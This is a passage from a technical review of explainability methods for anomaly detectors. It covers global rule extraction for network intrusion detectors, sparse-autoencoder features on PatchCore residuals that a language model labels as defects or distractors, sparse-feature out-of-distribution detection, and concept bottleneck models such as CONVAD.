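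The labels in this test came from the datasets, because human feedback is subjective and depends on experience. The results therefore show that DeepAID's explanations contain enough information for a program to sort alarms, but not that analysts would understand the explanations or label them correctly. Distiller also had 200 labelled examples of each attack, which Kitsune never saw.

### Rules for the whole detector

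A reference explains one alarm. Anyone can check that the detector accepts it, but it explains little about the next alarm. A global rule describes which inputs the detector accepts, so it predicts decisions on inputs that nobody has examined. For the linear autoencoder, the reference (0.3, 0.1) explains a single alarm, while the rule "the detector accepts inputs whose measurements differ by at most 0.2" covers every input.

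Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rules Refine the Riddle*, extract such rules from detectors of network intrusions and abnormal log entries. They use their method, GEAD, to compare what a detector has learned with what experts know, find where two detectors differ, and combine experts' knowledge with a detector's. They also tried it in a working control system for industrial equipment. According to Tsinghua University's *Research Team of INSC Wins Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024), GEAD won a conference prize for usable software with reproducible results.

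*Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from a different team. The method first divides the normal data into groups with a decision tree, using the detector's own outputs to choose the splits. For example, one computer's traffic might split into web services and databases. For each group, the method draws a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, then moves its sides towards the detector's boundary. An input inside any box counts as normal.

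The linear autoencoder shows why the groups matter. Suppose the normal data lies along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A single box around it covers the whole square, including the anomaly (0.9, 0.1). Five smaller boxes along the diagonal, each 0.2 wide, exclude that anomaly. But they also exclude (0.19, 0.21), which falls between two boxes even though the detector copies it almost perfectly. More boxes would follow the diagonal more closely but would be harder to read.

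A rule can agree with the detector on normal data and still describe it poorly. The single box matches the detector on all normal data along the diagonal, yet the detector would reject 64% of the area inside the box. If a set of rules matches the detector on all of 9,900 ordinary connections but only half of 100 unusual ones, the overall agreement is still 99.5%. For a detector of rare events, the 100 unusual connections matter most. A stricter test would use inputs near the edges and corners of the boxes and report agreement on them separately.

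Li and colleagues compared their rules with five other methods on four detectors and four datasets. They report that their rules matched the detectors better and were more robust. They measured performance on attacks and normal traffic separately, which reduces the problem of the 9,900 ordinary connections. But attacks in a benchmark may lie so far from normal traffic that almost any box drawn around that traffic excludes them.

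Global rules can also explain individual alarms. Li and colleagues move an anomaly into the nearest box and report which features had to change. This is faster to check by eye than the result of a new search. The moved input satisfies the rules, but it is a counterfactual for the detector only if the detector accepts it too.

Rules like these suit security data because the features have names, such as packet length or number of connections. A limit on a single pixel's brightness would mean little, so the approach doesn't transfer directly to images.

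Li and colleagues also suggest running the extracted rules in firewalls in place of the original detector. The rules would then be the detection mechanism, so any disagreement with the neural network would matter only if it let attacks through or caused false alarms. *IDSForge* (2026) goes further and proposes an intrusion detector that learns rules directly.

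## Splitting an industrial detector's signal into labelled features

An image detector's embedding is harder to read than a rule about packet length because the numbers in it have no names. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) tried to supply names for PatchCore, which scores an image by how far its patch embeddings lie from a stored bank of normal ones. They split each patch's deviation from normal into features and had a language model label each feature as a sign of a defect or as harmless variation. They then edited the features to see whether PatchCore got better at detecting defects.

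Splitting the deviation is useful because PatchCore measures only its length. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) points out that the standard distance treats all directions of the embedding alike, so glare and a scratch that each move an embedding by 3 count equally. That paper rescales the directions using statistics of the normal data, whereas De Santis and colleagues change them according to what each appears to represent.

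### Units that respond to several patterns

Reading the embedding one unit at a time doesn't work well, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern its own direction across many units. Suppose two units have to represent three patterns:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
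|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1 | 0 |
| Scratch | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Stain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 changes with all three patterns, so its value alone can't identify which of them is present. The two units together can, because the three patterns' directions are 120 degrees apart. Glare of strength 2 gives the embedding (2, 0), whose dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only glare, at the correct strength. But if all three patterns occur at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0) and can't be recovered. The scheme works only when few patterns occur at once.

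A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is and sets all but a few activations to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features to approximate the original vector. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these networks for discovery, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Sparsity often produces interpretable features but doesn't guarantee them.

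### The residual and its 64 features

De Santis and colleagues call the difference between a patch embedding $z_p$ and its nearest entry $m_p$ in PatchCore's bank the residual:

$$r_p=z_p-m_p$$

They trained a sparse autoencoder on these residuals, with a separate one for each product category. Using residuals instead of embeddings encourages the features to describe departures from normality and not the normal appearance of the product. The autoencoder computes

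$$h_p=\mathrm{TopK}_4\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top r_p)\right),\qquad \hat r_p=Wh_p.$$

The matrix $W$ has 64 columns, each a vector of length 1. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps the four largest. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat r_p$ as close as possible to $r_p$, and the remainder is $\epsilon_p=r_p-\hat r_p$.

Because the encoder and decoder share one matrix, it is easy to calculate how a single feature affects the distance. If feature $j$ is active, its activation $h_j$ is exactly the length of the residual along the direction $w_j$. Multiplying the activation by $\alpha$ changes the squared distance from $m_p$ to

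$$\|r_p+(\alpha-1)h_jw_j\|^2=\|r_p\|^2+(\alpha^2-1)h_j^2.$$

Removing the feature ($\alpha=0$) therefore always reduces the distance, and amplifying it always increases the distance. In a version with separate matrices, 3.34% of removals increased the distance. The guarantee covers only one feature at a time, because if two active features had the same direction, removing both would subtract the same part of the residual twice.

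The training residuals came from a calibration set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, so this method needs labelled anomalies. The sets were small, with a median of 20 images per category on the four main benchmarks.

### Labels from a language model

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, labelled the features. For each feature, it received the calibration patches that activated the feature most, with close-ups and maps of the activation. It also received patches with similar embeddings that didn't activate the feature at all, and a grid of normal images. It then wrote a short description and chose one of three labels:

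- **Anomaly**, for a defect in the product or its arrangement.
- **Distractor**, for ordinary variation, image artefacts or anything unrelated to the product.
- **Uncertain**, for mixed or unclear evidence.

On average, it labelled 22 of the 64 features in a category as anomalies, 41 as distractors and fewer than one as uncertain. Labelling one category cost about $3.

Some labels depended on where a pattern occurred. In one capsule category, GPT-5.6 Sol described a feature as a "dark smudge or stain on the background fabric" and labelled it a distractor, although a smudge on a capsule would be a defect. In another capsule category, it labelled "capsule surface defects or markings" as uncertain. This feature may still combine two patterns, since markings can be part of a normal capsule.

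The edit sets the activations of distractors to zero, multiplies those of anomalies by a factor $\alpha$ and leaves uncertain features alone. For each category, De Santis and colleagues picked the $\alpha$ between 1 and 5 that gave the best AUROC on the calibration images. They then rebuilt the embedding from the edited activations $\tilde h_p$:

$$\tilde z_p=m_p+W\tilde h_p+\epsilon_p$$

Adding back the remainder preserves everything the 64 features don't represent. PatchCore then searches its unchanged bank for the nearest neighbour of $\tilde z_p$ and computes the score as usual.

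For example, suppose there are only two features, glare and scratch, with perpendicular directions. The edit removes glare and doubles scratch, and the nearest neighbour stays the same:

| Patch | Residual (glare, scratch) | Distance | Edited residual | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 8) | 8 |
| Normal | (3, 0.5) | 3.04 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The defective patch was 1.6 times as far from the bank as the normal one before the edit and is 8 times as far after it. The new search might find a closer entry, so 8 and 1 are upper bounds on the real distances. If the language model had swapped the two labels, both residuals would become (6, 0) and PatchCore could no longer distinguish the patches.

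### Results on 40 product categories

De Santis and colleagues tested the method on 40 categories from MVTec AD, MVTec AD 2, VisA and MVTec LOCO AD. VisA is another collection of industrial products, and MVTec LOCO AD includes logical anomalies, such as a missing component. PatchCore used embeddings from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer.

Removing distractors raised the average AUROC from 0.8724 to 0.8808, amplifying anomalies raised it to 0.8819, and doing both raised it to 0.8857. With the same feature labels and $\alpha$, the combined edit also raised the AUROC from 0.8066 to 0.8210 on test images altered by changes in brightness and contrast, blur and noise. The gain was largest for the strongest corruptions, at 1.83 percentage points.

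The calibration images could have improved detection without any labelled features, so the study included several controls:

| Method | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.8724 | 0.8066 |
| PatchCore with the normal calibration images added to its bank | 0.8751 | 0.8083 |
| Linear classifier trained on normal and calibration images | 0.7872 | 0.7688 |
| Combined edit, random labels | 0.8545 | 0.789 |
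| Combined edit, labels from calibration scores | 0.8811 | 0.8190 |
| Combined edit, labels from the language model | 0.8857 | 0.8210 |

The most informative control uses each feature's activation as an anomaly score on the calibration images, then labels the feature an anomaly if the AUROC is above 0.5 and a distractor if it is below. These labels don't depend on what the feature looks like, yet they achieve about two thirds of the improvement on the original images and most of it on the corrupted ones. Interpreting the features adds less than half a percentage point on average.

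The gains also vary between benchmarks. VisA rose from 0.8953 to 0.9242 and accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. MVTec AD had little room to improve and rose from 0.9859 to 0.9886, while MVTec AD 2 rose from 0.6440 to 0.6626.

The score on MVTec LOCO AD fell slightly, from 0.8430 to 0.8419. The same features reached 0.8570 with labels from calibration scores, so the language model evidently mislabelled some of them, even though its prompts for this benchmark described the correct arrangement of the parts. The drop therefore doesn't show that features of single patches can't represent logical anomalies.

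### RobustAD and real changes in the photographs

Pemula and colleagues created RobustAD because artificial corruptions often fail to capture the complexity of real changes in lighting, position and background. Its three categories are circuit boards, metal parts and piled bags. The calibration sets here were larger, with a median of 150 images, and came from photographs taken under the original conditions. On new photographs taken under those conditions, the combined edit raised PatchCore's AUROC from 0.8745 to 0.9056. The table shows the results under changed conditions:

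| Labels for the combined edit | Circuit boards | Metal parts | Piled bags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PatchCore) | 0.3943 | 0.6415 | 0.7849 | 0.6069 |
| From calibration scores | 0.2891 | 0.6255 | 0.7769 | 0.5638 |
| From the language model | 0.5208 | 0.6574 | 0.8016 | 0.6599 |

The combined edit's average gain of 5.3 percentage points is larger than its gain on any of the four main benchmarks, but four fifths of it comes from circuit boards. Amplifying anomalies without removing distractors did slightly better, with an average of 0.6723. On the boards, PatchCore originally gave normal images higher scores than defective ones in most cases. The combined edit removed this harmful bias but only brought PatchCore to about the level of guessing, so the detector is still not usable there. On the other two categories, the average rose from 0.713 to 0.730.

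Labelling features by their calibration scores made PatchCore worse in all three categories. A likely reason is that a feature can coincide with defects in the calibration set without being a sign of one. For example, if background smudges happen to appear mostly with defective products, they would be labelled anomalies, though someone who knows what the factory inspects can see that they aren't. De Santis and colleagues conclude that interpreting the features provides information that the scores lack, especially under real changes.

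However, the language model had information beyond the calibration images, because its prompt for circuit boards listed the defects as missing components, scratches and melted solder. This list could account for part of its advantage, and repeating the labelling without it would be an easy check. The linear classifier, which used no interpretation, also reached 0.6482 under changed conditions, close to the combined edit's 0.6599.

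### Testing one feature at a time

The combined edit changes dozens of features at once, so a higher AUROC doesn't show that each label is right. De Santis and colleagues therefore also removed or doubled each feature on its own in all test images and reran PatchCore. They compared the average change in score on normal and anomalous images across all 43 categories. The p-values include a correction for running four tests:

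| Label | Edit | Expected effect on the score | p-value for a difference between normal and anomalous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Removed | Falls more on anomalous images | $2.07\times10^{-6}$ |
| Anomaly | Doubled | Rises more on anomalous images | $1.73\times10^{-6}$ |
| Distractor | Removed | Similar on both | 0.346 |
| Distractor | Doubled | Similar on both | 0.0755 |

Features labelled as anomalies behaved as expected on average. The evidence about distractors is weaker, because a large p-value doesn't prove there is no difference. Doubling the distractors also raised the scores of normal images somewhat more. The labels were most informative for the features with the largest effects.

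Removing a single feature lowered the anomaly score of a normal image in a category of cans by 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol described that feature as "localized glossy glare or specular highlight". In a photograph of piled bags with an anomaly, removing the feature described as an "upside-down (flipped) packet label" lowered the score by 42%. Effects this large are unusual. Average effects are smaller, partly because they include many images in which the feature is hardly active.

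These tests are better evidence for the labels than for the descriptions, because a feature described as glare would also pass if it responded to some other pattern equally common in normal and anomalous images.

### How much of the score the features explain

An edit shows how the score changes when someone alters one part of the signal, so it is stronger evidence of a cause than a heatmap. But the edit changes the embedding, not the photograph. Removing an active feature shortens the distance to the original neighbour as a matter of algebra, but glare on a real can may not activate the glare feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such features as a source of hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. MVTec AD 2 would suit this because it has photographs of the same scene under several conditions. If the feature's label is right,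 the feature should activate when a change of light adds glare to a can and deactivate when the glare disappears.

No benchmark has correct labels for individual features, so nobody can directly measure how often the language model is right. De Santis and colleagues call the descriptions hypotheses and note that one feature may still respond to several patterns. They repeated the labelling on ten categories with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 gave the same label to 81% of features, but each agreed with Qwen3.5 on less than 70%. Two models that picked labels at random in GPT-5.6 Sol's usual proportions would agree on about 53%. All three sets of labels improved detection, so the overall gain is weak evidence that any particular label is correct.

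The detector also tolerates a lot of wrong labels. Removing the usual number of distractors, but choosing them at random, lowered the average AUROC only from 0.8724 to 0.8716. The remainder $\epsilon_p$ explains much of this. On the four main benchmarks, the cosine similarity between a test residual and its reconstruction averaged between 0.50 and 0.55, so the 64 features account for only about 25% to 30% of the residual's squared length. Here is how PatchCore performed with each part alone:

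| Part of the residual | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full residual | 0.8724 |
| Reconstruction from the 64 features | 0.8368 |
| Remainder | 0.8697 |

PatchCore can therefore rank the images almost as well without anything the features represent. The labels describe a part of its signal that an engineer can usefully adjust, but they don't explain most of its successful detections. De Santis and colleagues note that random edits don't ruin the detector even without the remainder. The edits do much more damage in that case, though. Random removals lower the AUROC from 0.8368 to 0.7807.

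The improvement also depends on the network that supplies the embeddings. On five categories, the combined edit raised the AUROC by 2.86 percentage points with DINOv3 and 1.78 with another transformer, SwinV2. With WideResNet-50, a common choice for PatchCore, it lowered the AUROC by 0.19. But WideResNet-50 scored 0.9213 on these categories before the edit, nearly as high as DINOv3 after it (0.9255). A factory could have obtained most of this gain by switching from DINOv3 to WideResNet-50, although the edited DINOv3 was clearly better on corrupted images.

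De Santis and colleagues also applied the method to a detector that reconstructs embeddings with a linear autoencoder. The combined edit raised its AUROC by 2 points on the original images of the same five categories but barely changed it on corrupted ones.

In the four main benchmarks, the calibration anomalies came from the same test sets as the evaluation anomalies, so the study doesn't show what happens when a factory encounters a type of defect missing from the calibration set. Keeping the remainder should preserve some ability to detect such a defect, but the defect could also activate a feature labelled as a distractor, and the edit would then hide part of it.

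### Sparse features in object classifiers

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used a sparse autoencoder to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. They trained it on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarize a whole image, and found that each ImageNet class has its own set of strongly active features, with little overlap between classes. Photographs from a nature collection that the classifier mistook for plant pots activated the plant pot features less strongly than images of real plant pots did, and hardly activated those of an unrelated class. This fits the Familiarity Hypothesis, since these photographs activated some familiar features, but only weakly.

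Their anomaly score doesn't use this weakness directly. It takes the activations of the predicted class's main features, divides them by their sum to get proportions $P$, and compares these with the class's average proportions $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_iP_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

An unfamiliar image that activated every main feature at exactly half the usual strength would get a perfect score of 0. The method works to the extent that unfamiliar images also have flatter profiles, as Oh and colleagues observed.

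*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares an image's sparse features with the average for its predicted class in several layers of the network. With a vision transformer, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.924 on eight sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. With ResNet-50, the difference was much smaller, at 0.896 compared with 0.893. Adding earlier layers helped in every test, especially with corrupted images and textures.

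Karmacharya and colleagues also had a language model label each feature from the ImageNet images that activated it most. The model then judged whether the labels of a test image's most active features fitted that image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar or corrupted ones. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a feature labelled from photographs of dogs can hardly describe a handwritten digit. They treat the result as a diagnostic, not as evidence of a cause, because a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one. They didn't edit the features to test this.

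*SPG* (2026) builds the detector itself from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It constructs one guide vector for normal patches and another for anomalous ones, then applies them to products outside its training data.

### Naming the concepts in advance

In a concept bottleneck model, people or another model choose the concepts before training, and the network must predict them before it predicts anything else. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONVAD, a detector of this kind for industrial products. For hazelnuts, its concepts include "hole" and "visible ink". Concept $j$ contributes $w_j\hat c_j$, its learned weight times its predicted strength, to the anomaly score. A second branch of the network produces a heatmap and can also raise an alarm.

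Named concepts reduced accuracy when the training data included no real anomalies. With only artificial defects, the concept branch had an AUROC of 0.77 on MVTec AD, the heatmap branch had 0.90, and the two combined had 0.81. With all the real anomalies in the training data, the concept branch reached 0.97. Part of the problem is visible with metal nuts, where the artificial defects formed their own cluster and most real defects had concept predictions like those of normal nuts. Adding one real example of each defect raised the AUROC for metal nuts from 0.66 to 0.84.

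In a study with 32 participants, 73.5% of CONVAD's explanations were effective, meaning that the participant found the explanation at least partly helpful and judged correctly whether the detector was right. For Anomaly-OV, which explains its decisions in sentences, 60.7% were effective. CONVAD's explanations also misled people less often, in 3.1% of cases compared with 11.7%. But participants saw CONVAD's heatmaps as well as its concepts, and Anomaly-OV doesn't produce heatmaps, so the heatmaps may explain part of the difference.

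A user can also correct a wrongly predicted concept, and CONVAD then recalculates the score. In tests of the version trained on artificial defects, Stropeni and colleagues found that correcting most concepts brought the AUROC close to 1 in most categories, but made detection worse for transistors and toothbrushes. However, a user must already have found a defect, such as a hole in a hazelnut, to tell the detector about it.
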